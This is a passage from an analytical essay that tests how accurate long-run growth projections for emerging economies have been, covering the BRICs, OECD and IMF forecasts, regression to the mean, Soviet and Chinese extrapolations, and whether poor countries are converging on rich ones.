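Goldman Sachs raised its 2010–19 projections for all four countries in 2011, after they had boomed for most of the years since its 2003 projections.

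| Average real growth a year, 2010–19 | 2003 vintage | 2011 vintage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| India | 5.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Russia | 3.6% | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Brazil | 4.0% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Average error, ignoring signs | 1.8 points | 1.9 points | |

The new data did not improve the projections on average. In 2003 the bank was moderately wrong about all four countries. Its upward revisions in 2011 made the projections almost exactly right for China and India, but too high by three or four percentage points a year for Brazil and Russia.

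Over ten years, Brazil's projected growth rate would have made its economy 69% larger, but its actual rate made it 15% larger. This comparison understates the error in the 2011 projection, which was published that December, when Brazil's 7.5% growth in 2010 was already known. Without 2010, the projected average for 2011–19 was about 5.2% a year and the actual average was about 0.7%.

Both vintages beat the simple assumption that every country would grow at the world average, which was 3.8% a year at PPP. That assumption misses the four countries' growth by 2.8 percentage points on average, and both vintages score about two thirds against it. All of their advantage comes from China and India. For Brazil and Russia alone, the assumption's average error is about 2 points, the same as the 2003 vintage's, while the 2011 vintage's is 3.6. The comparison favors the assumption, because nobody knew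 the world average in advance.

Daly and Gedminas scored the 2011 projections themselves and found that growth had fallen short by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year, which makes output about 6% smaller than projected after ten years. The average is weighted, and the accurate projections for the US, China and India dominate it, so the shortfall in other countries was generally larger.

The published comparison of projected and actual growth covers 24 countries. Growth was below the projection in 19 of them, equal to it in Germany and India, and above it in the US, China and Turkey. The unweighted average shortfall is 1.1 percentage points, nearly twice the headline figure. The average is 2.3 points for the six Latin American countries and 0.4 for the six rich ones.

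Daly and Gedminas write that Indonesia slightly outperformed the 2011 projection, but their table lists 5.4% growth against a projected 6%. They are right that the misses varied a lot between countries, but nearly all the misses were in the same direction. If the errors were just noise, about as many countries should have grown faster than projected as slower.

The 2022 vintage cannot be scored properly yet, but its projections for the current decade show how the bank responded.

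| Projected real growth a year, 2020–29 | 2003 vintage | 2011 vintage | 2022 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| India | 5.8% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Russia | 3.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Brazil | 3.8% | 4.7% | 1.9% |

The projections rose after a decade of strong growth and fell after a weak one. China's projection is almost back to its original level. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because by December 2022 the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already lowered the decade's average growth. For 2024–29, a period less affected by those shocks, Daly and Gedminas projected growth of 4.0% for China, 5.8% for India, 1.2% for Russia and 2.4% for Brazil.

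In 2024 all four countries grew faster than that. This is weak evidence about their long-run growth, because all four also beat the first projections in 2004, and twenty years later two of them were far below the projected path.

### What O'Neill and a critic concluded

Jim O'Neill, who coined the acronym, told The Wall Street Journal in 2013 that if he were to change the name, he would keep only the C. In 2021, he judged that the first decade had gone better than he expected but that the second had been disappointing for Brazil and Russia.

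The growth figures support that second verdict. The 2013 remark is harsh on India, whose growth matched the 2011 projection almost exactly. It makes more sense when GDP is measured in dollars, because China accounted for 69% of the four countries' combined GDP in 2025, compared with a projected 59%.

In a later, more favourable assessment for Goldman Sachs, Daly and Gedminas write that "most of the key features" of the bank's 2003 and 2011 projections remained intact. This is true of the broad claim that economic weight would shift towards large emerging economies, especially in Asia. It is hard to reconcile with how the projections for Brazil and Russia, half of the original group, turned out.

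In *Broken BRICs* (2012), the investor Ruchir Sharma, then at Morgan Stanley, argued that the four countries had little in common apart from being the largest economies in their regions, and that the boom of the 2000s had misled people into expecting poor countries in general to catch up with rich ones. He deserves credit for publishing this before Brazil's deep recession and the collapse of Russia's growth.

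His first point has held up very well. A model with nearly the same equations for all four countries could not produce anything like the divergence that followed. His second point went too far. Daly and Gedminas find that growth slowed in both rich and poor countries in 2010–19, but income per head still grew faster in the poorer ones. Catch-up therefore continued on average, although Brazil's growth was far from that average.

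### Good growth forecasts and bad investments

Wilson and Purushothaman told investors that choosing the right emerging markets could become increasingly important. Even a correct growth projection was not enough to choose well.

The first warning came in 2005, when O'Neill and colleagues reported that share prices in Brazil, Russia and India had risen by around 150% since 2003. Chinese shares had done poorly over the same period, even though China was the fastest-growing of the four. They attributed this poor performance to peculiarities of the local market, and noted that buying shares there might not be the best way to invest in China's growth.

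More generally, stock returns can lag GDP growth because listed companies' profits may grow more slowly than GDP. When companies issue new shares, each share also gets a smaller part of the profits. If total profits grow 8% a year and the number of shares grows 6% a year, profits per share grow only about 2%. Investors can also pay too much at the start, because share prices already reflect the growth that investors expect. Shares can then fall even if that growth arrives.

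In 2015 Goldman Sachs's asset management arm merged its BRIC fund into a broader emerging-markets fund, after the BRIC fund's assets had fallen almost 90% from their 2010 peak. At the time, China and India were growing about as fast as the bank had projected in 2011. In 2022 Daly and Gedminas titled their chapter on investment "EM Unlikely to Continue to Underperform" (EM means emerging markets).

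## How accurate were the OECD, IMF and World Bank?

Goldman Sachs had a commercial reason to be optimistic about the BRICs because it ran a fund that invested in them. The OECD, the IMF and the World Bank had no such fund, but their growth projections for emerging economies were also mostly too high. In 2012 the OECD projected growth for China, India, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Russia, and all six have so far grown more slowly than projected, by an average of about 1.5 percentage points a year.

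### How the OECD's 2012 model worked

The OECD's *Looking to 2060* calculates each country's output from its capital, its number of workers, their schooling and a productivity term. Productivity grows at the global rate of technical progress, an assumed 1.3% a year, plus a catch-up term. Unlike in Goldman Sachs's 2003 formula, each country moves towards a productivity level that depends on its own structural conditions, such as its openness to trade and how far its regulations restrict competition. A country with poor conditions moves towards a lower level, so it has less catching up to do and grows more slowly.

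This should have made the projections for countries like Brazil more cautious. But the baseline also assumed that countries with restrictive regulations would gradually move to the OECD average, which raised their ceilings. It assumed that pension ages would rise with life expectancy, that adults would average two more years of schooling by 2060, and that the financial crisis of 2008–09 had lowered the level of output but not its trend growth rate. The OECD's economists called the resulting outlook "relatively benign".

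These projections did not include exchange rates, so their errors have no currency component. The OECD's best-known figures are for total GDP, which it projected would grow 6.6% a year in China and 6.7% in India over 2011–30. Per head, it projected 6.4% for China and 5.6% for India. India's rate is much lower per head because the OECD expected its population to grow much faster than China's.

### The score after 14 years

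The projected rates below cover 2011–30, and the outcomes are averages of official figures, rounded to the nearest half point. The last column shows how fast each economy would have to grow in 2026–30 to reach its projected average.

| Average real growth a year | Trend, 1995–2011 | Projected, 2011–30 | Outcome, 2012–19 | Outcome, 2012–25 | Needed, 2026–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10.0% | 6.6% | 7% | 6% | 8% |
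| India | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6% | 8% |
| Indonesia | 4.4% | 5.3% | 5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Brazil | 3.3% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 13% |
| South Africa | 3.4% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 1% | 12% |
| Russia | 5.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 7% |

None of the six countries is likely to reach the OECD's projection. The comparison slightly understates the OECD's error for China, because its economists expected Chinese growth to slow over the period and so projected growth above the 6.6% average for the years to 2025.

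The projections missed by much more for some countries than for others. Up to 2019, India and Indonesia were growing at close to the projected rate, and the pandemic explains much of their later shortfall. Brazil and South Africa were already far behind by 2019. At the projected rate, Brazil's economy would have grown by 76% between 2011 and 2025, but it grew by about 17%.

The OECD correctly expected growth to slow in China, India and Russia, which had been growing fastest. It expected growth to speed up in Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, but Indonesia grew at about its old rate and the other two slowed sharply. So the worst errors came from projecting that slow growers would improve, much more than from assuming that booms would last.

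Missing reforms probably don't explain this, judging by the OECD's own estimates. Its economists calculated that a much bolder reform programme than the baseline's would add only 0.3 percentage points a year to world growth. Even if the lack of the baseline's modest reforms had lowered Brazil's growth by several times that much, most of its three-point miss would remain unexplained.

The OECD's projections were still more accurate than simply assuming that every country would grow at the world average, which was about 3.2% a year over 2012–25. Their average error was about 0.7 times that of the simple rule, a ratio similar to that of the Goldman Sachs projections. As with Goldman Sachs, the advantage came mainly from China and India, and the rule was more accurate for Brazil and South Africa. The OECD's projection of 2.3% a year for the US was almost exactly right.

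### Which way the revisions went

The OECD made its first big cut to its projections for China and India within two years. In 2012, it projected that their combined GDP would grow from about a third of the OECD countries' total to more than all of it by 2060. The Norwegian government's *The Long-term global outlook for interest rates* reports that in the May 2014 projections, the two countries reached only 73% of the OECD total. If both projections start from a third, the later one implies that the two countries' growth advantage over the OECD is at least 0.6 percentage points a year smaller for fifty years.

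*The Long View*, the OECD's 2018 edition, dropped reforms from the baseline, so some projections would have fallen even if the OECD's economists had not changed their view of any country. In 2012 the OECD had projected that China would produce 28% of the output of the 42 countries it covered in both 2030 and 2060. But according to Drishti IAS's *OECD'S Forecast for Global Economy in 2060* (2018), a summary for Indian exam candidates, the new projections had China's share of world output peaking at about 27% in the 2030s and then declining.

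The 2018 projections also included a trade-war scenario, in which a return to 1990 tariff levels lowers long-run living standards worldwide by at least 14%, according to BusinessLIVE's *What the world could look like in 2060* (2018).

Voronoi's *Projections* (2024), a chart on a data-graphics site, lists growth rates of GDP per head in individual countries for 2020–30. The chart does not name its source, but the numbers probably come from the OECD's 2021 projections, because the countries and dates match.

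| Growth in GDP per head a year | 2012 vintage, for 2011–30 | 2012 vintage, for 2030–60 | Voronoi chart, for 2020–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| India | 5.6% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Indonesia | 4.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Brazil | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| South Africa | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Russia | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Some decline between the first and last columns is no surprise, because they cover different years and the OECD already expected in 2012 that all six countries would eventually slow down. The new rates for China, India and Indonesia lie between the two older columns, roughly where a gradual slowdown would put them. But the OECD has lost confidence in growth in Brazil, South Africa and Russia. Their new rates are lower even than those it had projected for 2030–60, when these countries were supposed to be richer and have less catching up left.

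At least one revision was upward. In 2021, the OECD's *The long game* projected that trend growth in the OECD and G20 countries would fall from about 3% to 1.5% in 2060, mainly because the large emerging economies would slow down. In 2023, the OECD projected a fall to 1.7%, with growth in the emerging G20 economies slowing from 4.5% to 2%, according to Business Recorder's *OECD sees long-term growth prospects almost halving in major economies*.

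The OECD's latest long-run projections changed the catch-up rule. In *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, Guillemette (2025) let every country converge towards the US level of labour efficiency (a measure similar to TFP), but at different speeds. The speed depends on the rule of law, openness to the world economy and past inflation, all of which he held at their current values. A country with average scores closes about 1.3% of its remaining gap each year. The emerging G20 economies close 1.1% and the advanced ones 2%. For a country at half the US level, closing 1.1% of the gap each year adds about 0.8 percentage points to annual efficiency growth, and closing 2% adds about 1.4.

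This change lowered the projections for several emerging economies, including Brazil and India. Its effect on South Africa is less clear, because Guillemette does not single the country out for either a cut or an increase. Russia is still in the model, but *Additional methodological information*, an annex to the 2025 vintage, omits it from the list of countries whose projections the OECD normally shows.

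Guillemette warns that such revisions are more likely to come from new data and changes of method than from a changed view of a country's prospects. That is a fair warning about any single country, but he estimated the new rule on data for 1996–2023, so the disappointing 2010s influenced it. The assumed rate of technical progress has also fallen to 1% a year, from 1.5% in versions published before 2019, and he attributes that cut to the slowdown in productivity growth. So the OECD's economists have partly learned from their errors by changing the method.

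One remaining source of optimism in the new OECD model is its momentum term, which fades with a half-life of about six years. Goldman Sachs's 2022 model also has a fading momentum term. As the OECD's term fades, projected productivity growth picks up in sub-Saharan Africa, which has recently grown much more slowly than expected given its distance from the US level. The OECD's 2012 projections for Brazil and South Africa were wrong because they were based on a similar improvement.

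Climate researchers also rely on long-run growth projections, because emissions depend on output. *Long-run GDP growth framework and scenarios for the world economy*, an OECD paper that predates the 2012 vintage, has a baseline in which world GDP grows about 3.75% a year from 2005 to 2050, roughly the middle of the range that emissions modellers were using at the time. World growth averaged about 3.4% over the first 20 years, so it would have to average 4% over the next 25 to match the baseline. Guillemette projects 2.7% in the early 2030s and 2.1% in the early 2040s. If he is even roughly right, a typical growth path in the climate scenarios of that period was much too high.

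### What IMF and World Bank staff projected

IMF and World Bank staff project growth 20 years ahead when they assess whether a poor country's government can carry its debts. In *Prognosis*, Giang Ho and Paolo Mauro (2015) collected 308 of these projections, made between 2006 and 2013 for 70 countries, and compared them with a simple statistical rule based on the history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2010. Unusually fast or slow growth tended to fade in that history, so the rule moves each country's growth most of the way towards the average.

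The table applies the typical staff projection and the rule to three hypothetical countries. The middle one had grown at the sample's average rate.

| Growth per head in the past decade | Typical staff projection for the next decade | Statistical rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.9 points |
| 2.4% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.1 points |
| 6% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 1.3 points |

Forecasters expect booms to last, as summaries of this research usually say, but most of the gap is present even for a country that hasn't grown at all. Staff expected fast growers to stay fast and slow growers to recover by more than history would suggest. Ho and Mauro caution against dividing the bias too neatly between these two habits, but the second looks very much like the OECD's mistake with Brazil and South Africa.

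The gap was larger for projections 20 years ahead and smaller for those three or five years ahead. Ho and Mauro also found gaps of similar size in forecasts for the major emerging economies by the OECD and Consensus Economics, a firm that averages private economists' forecasts.

These comparisons test staff projections against a statistical rule rather than outcomes, so they show that staff were more optimistic than the rule, but not that they were wrong. The oldest of the 20-year paths date from 2006 and are only now ending. The rule's forecasts could also be too low. The rule is based largely on decades in which poor countries were not catching up, and Daly and Gedminas find that convergence has since become more common. A forecaster who noticed this change early would have looked biased on this test.

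Ho and Mauro also ran a second test, which compared forecasts with actual growth, but only up to five years ahead. They took the IMF's forecasts for 188 countries, published in the *World Economic Outlook* each April from 1990 to 2007, and subtracted actual growth.

| How far ahead | Average overestimate of growth |
|---|---|
| Current year | 0.06 points |
| One year | 0.2 points |
| Two years | 0.3 points |
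| Three to five years | 0.34 points |

The best-known figure, 1.1 points, measures distance from a benchmark, so it doesn't show how far IMF and World Bank projections exceeded actual outcomes. The bias that Ho and Mauro measured against actual outcomes is about a third as large, though it covers different forecasts, horizons and countries.

The second test does support the first in two ways. The bias again grew with the forecast horizon, although it levelled off after three years. And when Ho and Mauro checked the statistical rule against outcomes, they found it considerably less biased than the IMF's past forecasts.

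### Private forecasters overshot too

Errors are larger in forecasts that look further ahead. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (2019), by the World Bank economists Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, uses Consensus Economics' forecasts of average growth six to ten years ahead. Its sample covers 20 advanced and 18 emerging economies, which together produce about 90% of world output.

Forecasts made a decade earlier were higher than actual world growth in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. The average overshoot was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for forecasts made three years ahead.

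The forecasts also followed recent experience, much as Goldman Sachs's successive projections did. The average long-term forecast rose during the boom, from 3% in 1998 to 3.4% in 2007. Kose and colleagues found that forecasters then cut their long-term projections in every country, by an average of 1.4 percentage points between 2007 and 2018. In 2010 they expected the world economy to grow 3.3% in 2020, but by 2018 their long-term forecast had fallen to 2.5%.

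One objection to the 1.2-point figure is that it covers only 11 years, beginning with the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. The 11 errors are also not independent, because that crisis and its aftermath affected most of them.

World output shrank by between 1% and 2% in 2009 at market exchange rates, while the forecast from a decade earlier would have been for growth of about 3%, a miss of roughly four to five points. By a rough calculation, excluding 2009 lowers the average overshoot to between 0.8 and 0.9 points over the other ten years, which is still large.

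The objection also applies to Ho and Mauro's second test. They dropped all forecasts made in 2008 or later to concentrate on normal times, but a five-year forecast from 2006 runs through 2011, so the outcomes still include the financial crisis. In the boom years of the mid-2000s, the IMF's forecasts were, if anything, too low.

Projections from after the crisis are better evidence, because forecasters already knew about it. The OECD's 2012 projections and Goldman Sachs's 2011 projections were both too high on average. In 2011 the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow more than 4.5% in 2016, but it grew only a little over 3%. By 2023 the IMF's five-year-ahead forecast had fallen to about 3%. The crisis explains part of the measured bias, but forecasters kept overestimating growth for years afterwards.

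### Why public institutions were optimistic

Lending may distort the forecasts. The IMF can normally lend only if a country's debt looks manageable, and faster projected growth makes it look more manageable. Ho and Mauro found that the IMF's forecasts were more optimistic for countries about to enter an IMF-supported programme.

Forecasts for these countries may also be too high because they assume that the government will carry out the programme's reforms, and some governments don't. In that case, growth would fall short of the forecast even if nobody had adjusted a number to justify a loan. The available tests can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true. Either way, anyone who relies on these forecasts should expect lower growth than they predict.

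Lending can't be the main explanation, though. Neither the OECD nor the private economists in the Consensus survey run rescue programmes, but Ho and Mauro found a similar bias in both. They also point out that the OECD uses a single documented model for all countries, which leaves less room for staff to favour a particular government. The optimism in such a model has to come from general assumptions, such as steady reform or a fading drag on growth.

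Official targets could also matter, because forecasters often take a government's reform plans as given, and institutions can find it awkward to contradict a member government's growth target. But this explanation has the same weakness as the lending one, since private forecasters have no member governments and also overshot.

Ho and Mauro's other explanation seems more convincing across forecasting organizations. Schooling, laws and institutions change slowly, so forecasters have trouble naming a reason for a fast-growing country to slow down. They are also unlikely to include another civil war or debt crisis in the baseline for a country that has just had one.

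This produces a bias even when every forecaster is honest and well informed. Suppose a country grows 4% a year in three decades out of four and doesn't grow in the other, because of a crisis whose timing nobody can predict. The most likely growth rate for the next decade is 4%, and a forecaster who publishes it will be right three times out of four. But the country's average growth is 3%, so over many decades the forecasts will be too high by an average of one percentage point.

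### Does accuracy matter?

Liu and McKibbin argue that long-term projections should be judged by whether they led to appropriate policy decisions, not by their accuracy. They see projections as a way to work out what a scenario implies. They note that baselines leave out technological breakthroughs and political upheavals because nobody can say what form these will take.

A projection that gets GDP wrong can still be useful for some purposes. For example, a government can learn a lot from it about whether ageing will strain its pension system, because the age structure of the population is fairly predictable.

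It is a poor defence of the projections used in debt assessments, where the decision depends directly on the growth rate. Ho and Mauro give the example of a government whose debt would stay at 50% of GDP if the economy grew as projected. Growth is instead one percentage point a year lower, and each percentage point of lost GDP adds 0.3% of GDP to the budget deficit. If the government doesn't raise taxes or cut spending, its debt passes 70% of GDP after ten years and 120% after twenty.

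## Does fast growth last?

Fast growth usually fades within a decade or two, and slow growth usually picks up. Economists call this regression to the mean, and it is the basis of the statistical rule that Ho and Mauro compared with official projections. A country's growth in a given decade depends partly on lasting features, such as its schools and laws, and partly on temporary luck, such as a high price for its exports. The fastest growers usually have both in their favour. Ten years later they still have the schools and laws, but on average they are no luckier than other countries, so their growth slows even if no force pulls it back.

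### How much one decade reveals about the next

In *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993) ranked 115 countries by growth in output per worker in 1960–73 and again in 1974–88. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Leaving out Botswana and the four East Asian "tigers" (South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong) halved the correlation between the two periods' growth rates.

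The factors economists used to explain growth, such as education and political stability, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 from one decade to the next. A country's rank in schooling hardly changes in ten years, so schooling cannot be the main reason its growth rank changes so much.

Bad data could produce the same pattern. If statisticians overestimate a country's GDP in 1970, its growth will look too fast in the 1960s and too slow in the 1970s. Easterly and colleagues checked for this by comparing periods at least a year apart, so that no single year's error affected both. The correlation stayed the same or fell.

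Two of the four economists, Pritchett and Summers, returned to the question twenty years later in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). Using data for up to 142 countries, they found correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 between countries' growth rates in adjacent decades, so growth in one decade explained only 6% to 13% of the variation in the next. With two decades in between, the correlation was 0.15 for one pair of decades and almost exactly zero for the other.

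Easterly and colleagues concluded that a perfect measure of every lasting influence on growth would explain only 60% of the differences in countries' growth over three decades. They assumed that a country's growth is the world average, plus a lasting advantage or disadvantage, plus luck that is independent from one decade to the next. If growth in successive decades has a correlation of one third, luck accounts for twice as much of the variance in a single decade as lasting differences do. Over thirty years luck partly averages out, and its variance falls to two thirds of the variance from lasting differences, which gives the 60% figure.

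### Turning the pattern into a forecast

Pritchett and Summers estimated this equation across countries:

Growth in the next decade = α + β × growth in the past decade + γ × ln(income per head) + error

Growth here is per head. The coefficient β is the share of a difference in past growth between countries that carries over into later growth. Extrapolating past growth means setting β to 1, and ignoring a country's record means setting it to 0. Their estimates of β ranged from about 0.2 to 0.33. The coefficient γ allows for convergence, and is negative when poorer countries grow faster.

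For a country with average income, Ho and Mauro's estimates give a growth forecast for the next decade of 1.26% plus 0.31 (β) times the past decade's annual growth rate. If the country grew 6% a year in the past decade, the forecast is 1.26 + 0.31 × 6, or about 3.1% a year. Applying the formula again to 3.1% gives 2.2% for the decade after that, and the forecast eventually settles at 1.8%.

Pritchett and Summers projected China's growth from its 2000–10 rate of 9.7% a year. Their equation multiplies that rate by 0.329 (β) and adds a constant of 6.8%, which gives 10%. It then subtracts about five points for income, leaving 5.0% a year for 2013–23. India had grown 6.0% a year, and the same equation gives it 4.2%.

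Extrapolation works well for some countries. Pritchett and Summers projected Denmark's income per head forward a hundred years from 1910, using its growth rate from around that time, 1.9% a year. The result was within about 1% of Denmark's actual income per head in 2010. But Denmark was already growing at close to the world's long-run average of about 2%, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave nearly the same projection. The two methods give very different projections for a country growing at 8%.

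### The Soviet Union, Japan and $123 trillion

Paul Samuelson's introductory economics textbook made an embarrassing extrapolation of Soviet growth. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), the 1961 edition put Soviet output at about half of America's and projected that it would overtake America's between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012. Over nineteen years, the projected wait had barely shortened, from 23 to 36 years to 22 to 32 years. As late as 1989, according to Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, the book offered the Soviet Union as proof that a command economy "can function and even thrive".

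A rival textbook by Campbell McConnell shows that the underlying figures were flawed, as well as the extrapolation. It put Soviet output at half of America's in 1963 and Soviet growth at two to three times the American rate. If America grew 3% a year and the Soviet Union 6%, Soviet output would have passed America's before 1990. But the 1990 edition still put it at half. The growth rates and the relative sizes could not both be right, so the textbooks were probably extrapolating growth that had never happened.

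*Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) traces the optimism partly to an assumption that the Soviet economy used its resources efficiently, which implied that a country that invested more would grow faster. Left-wing sympathies are a less convincing explanation because, as Marginal Revolution points out, the textbooks by Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner were further to the left but avoided the mistake. Those two books described Soviet institutions in more detail and relied less on a simple model.

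Some economists did predict the Soviet slowdown. Krugman (1994), in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, describes how they split Soviet growth into its sources and found that more workers, schooling and machines explained nearly all of it. That kind of growth runs into diminishing returns. In his example, each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year, and the country invests 20% of its output. If each extra dollar of equipment adds 40 cents a year to output, output grows 8% a year. By the time equipment per worker has doubled, each worker produces $14,000, but an extra dollar of equipment adds perhaps 30 cents, so output grows only 6% at the same investment rate.

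Japan had faster productivity growth than the Soviet Union, but extrapolation failed there too. Krugman calculated that if 1963–73 growth rates had continued, Japan would have passed the US in income per head by 1985 and in total output by 1998. In 1992, Japan's income per head was 83% of the US level, and its total output was 42%.

Equitable Growth's *The United States Economy Today in the Transpacific Mirror* (2014) describes a prevailing belief that Japan would close its remaining gap in income per head with the United States by about 2015. But Japan's income per head was only 12% higher in 2011 than in 1991, according to Pritchett and Summers. It is now a little over 60% of the American level at purchasing power parity.

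The boldest forecast for China came from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who projected in *Capitalism and Democracy in 2040* (2007) that China's economy would grow 8.4% a year from 2000 to 2040 and reach $123 trillion, measured at PPP in 2000 dollars. That would be 40% of world output, compared with 14% for the US.

Fogel gave two reasons for his forecast. Workers were moving from farms to factories and offices, where they produced more, and this had been adding three percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. He also calculated that sending every teenager to high school and half of them to college would add more than six points to annual growth over the next generation.

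The education figure doesn't follow from his own numbers. He took a college graduate to be 3 times as productive as someone who had not completed ninth grade, and a high-school graduate 1.8 times. Even if no worker in China had completed ninth grade in 2000, and by 2040 half had finished college and the rest high school, average productivity would rise only 2.4-fold over the forty years, or 2.2% a year. The true effect would be smaller, because many Chinese workers already had more schooling and older workers don't go back to school.

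For a while China was ahead of Fogel's path. Its growth averaged about 10% a year until 2013 and about 8% over the whole of 2000–25. But to reach $123 trillion, the economy would now have to grow about 9% a year until 2040. At its recent 5%, it would reach about $70 trillion.

### Were the sceptics right about China and India?

Pritchett and Summers first presented their forecasts at a conference in 2013, so growth in 2013–23 is a real test of them. The outcomes below are averages of official figures, rounded to the nearest half percentage point.

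| Growth per head a year, 2013–23 | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 5.5% | 5% |
| Growth of 2000–10 continues | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| OECD's 2012 projection (average for 2011–30) | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Pritchett and Summers, main regression | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Pritchett and Summers, adjusted for population size | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Every country grows 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The main regression was closer than extrapolation for both China and India, though only narrowly for India. For China, extrapolation missed by about four percentage points a year and the regression by about half a point. In dollars at 2013 exchange rates and prices, extrapolation gave a Chinese economy of $23.6 trillion in 2023, and the regression gave $15.2 trillion. Applying China's actual growth to the same starting figure gives about $16 trillion.

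But few serious forecasters expected China to keep growing at 9.7%, as Pritchett and Summers acknowledged, so the OECD's projections are a better comparison. Pritchett and Summers mistook the OECD's total GDP growth rates for per-head rates. The correct per-head rates, shown in the table, were nearly as accurate as the regression overall. They were somewhat less accurate for China and about as accurate for India.

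The pandemic also made the sceptics' forecasts look more accurate. From 2014 to 2019, income per head grew a little over 6% a year in China and about 5.5% in India. Over those six years, the OECD's projections were almost exactly right, while the regression was more than a percentage point too low for both countries. For India, even extrapolation was more accurate than the regression. The IMF's forecasts for 2014–18, which Pritchett and Summers criticised for assuming too little regression to the mean, were about right for China and a percentage point too low for India.

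Pritchett and Summers also thought any slowdown was more likely to be sudden than gradual. They identified 28 episodes since 1950 in which a country's GDP per head grew more than 6% a year, with a median length of nine years. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown, and growth afterwards was typically about 2%. China's episode had already lasted longer than any other. Its growth then fell by about as much as the regression implied, but over many years and without a collapse.

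Sceptics about China have also been badly wrong. In 1994 Krugman compared two growth rates for China to 2010, 10% and what he called "a more realistic 7 percent". Growth averaged about 10%. His slower path put China's economy at 82% of America's by 2010, and later price surveys put it at 87% in 2011. These figures are close by coincidence, because the World Bank estimate he started from, 40% of US output, was probably far too high, which offset his low growth rate.

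Regression to the mean would have done no better at the time. China grew about 9% a year per head in the 1990s. From that, Ho and Mauro's coefficients would have forecast about 4% for 2000–10, less than half the actual rate. So the rule would have underestimated China's growth by more than five percentage points that decade, though it succeeded in the next. The main evidence for the rule is the average over many countries, and one decade of accurate forecasts for two of them adds only a little.

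### Are China and India too big for the rule?

One objection is that the regression treats China like Paraguay, even though China and India each have more people than most continents. Luck that affects one province should partly cancel out across a country that large, so national growth can be steady while the fastest-growing provinces keep changing. Consistent with this, Easterly and colleagues found that across 25 Chinese provinces between 1952 and 1985, fast growth in one period tended to be followed by slower growth in the next.

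Pritchett and Summers tested the objection by letting β vary with a country's size. They left China and India out of the estimation because these extreme cases would have dominated it. They found that growth was less persistent in larger countries, and pointed to Brazil after 1980 and Japan after 1991 as large economies that had stalled. This adjustment lowered the forecasts for the next decade to around 3% for China and between 3% and 4% for India.

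Adjusting for size made the forecasts considerably worse, as the score above shows, so a forecaster in 2013 would have done better to leave it out. The adjustment also required extending a pattern from much smaller countries to two that were several times larger than any in the sample. Two countries are too few, though, to show that size protects growth.

### The middle-income trap

Another explanation for slowdowns is the middle-income trap, the idea that growth tends to stall in countries that are neither poor nor rich. Their wages have risen too far for cheap manufacturing, but their firms can't yet compete in advanced industries. Barry Eichengreen, Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin found that slowdowns clustered at incomes of around $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000 per head.

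Pritchett and Summers compared this explanation with regression to the mean. They estimated how the chance of a marked slowdown varied with a country's income and how fast it had been growing.

| Estimated chance of a slowdown | Average past growth | China's past growth |
|---|---|---|
| At China's 2011 income ($7,110 per head) | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| At $20,000 per head | 5.7% | 15.7% |

Raising income per person from $7,110 to $20,000 adds little more than one percentage point to the chance of a slowdown, whereas growing as fast as China adds about ten. A poor or rich country would probably also slow down after a similar boom, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that a middle-income country is trapped.

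Other evidence also goes against the middle-income trap. *Glimpsing the End of Economic History?* (Roy, Kessler and Subramanian, 2016) found no sign that middle-income countries converge more slowly than poorer ones or have unusual difficulty becoming rich. So there is little reason to lower a country's growth projection just because it has reached middle income, though there is good reason to lower it after a boom.

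### Did the rules change in the 1990s?

A more serious objection to Ho and Mauro, and equally to Pritchett and Summers, is that most of their data comes from before poor countries began to catch up. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) finds that poorer countries have been growing faster than rich ones since the mid-1990s, and that their growth has become less volatile and more persistent. It also finds that middle-income countries have grown faster than all others since the mid-1980s.

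Michael Kremer, who had worked on the 1993 paper, reached a similar conclusion about convergence in *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021). They estimate that income gaps between countries widened by 0.5% a year in 1985–95 and narrowed by 0.7% a year in 2005–15. The change came partly from slower growth in rich countries after 2000 and partly from faster growth elsewhere.

They also found that poorer countries' policies and institutions had become more like those of rich countries, and that the remaining differences had become much weaker predictors of growth. In 1985, a political rights score one standard deviation higher predicted 0.6 percentage points more growth a year over the next decade. By 2005, it predicted almost no extra growth. This might mean that institutions matter less once they are no longer terrible, or that economists in the 1990s had fitted their equations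 too closely to a small sample.

Convergence may not continue, and Kremer and colleagues warn against extrapolating it. They note that some economists find no convergence when they measure from 1960, and that others suspect high commodity prices caused a temporary boom. Kremer and colleagues still found the trend in their own data after removing resource-rich countries.

Pritchett and Summers also accounted for convergence. In their most recent ten-year regressions, it added about 1.5 percentage points a year to China's predicted growth and 2 points to India's, an effect they called unusually large by historical standards. Including it improved their forecasts. A version without the income term predicts growth of only 4.3% for China and 3.5% for India in 2013–23, further from the outcome in both cases.

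### Can poor countries catch up if growth doesn't last?

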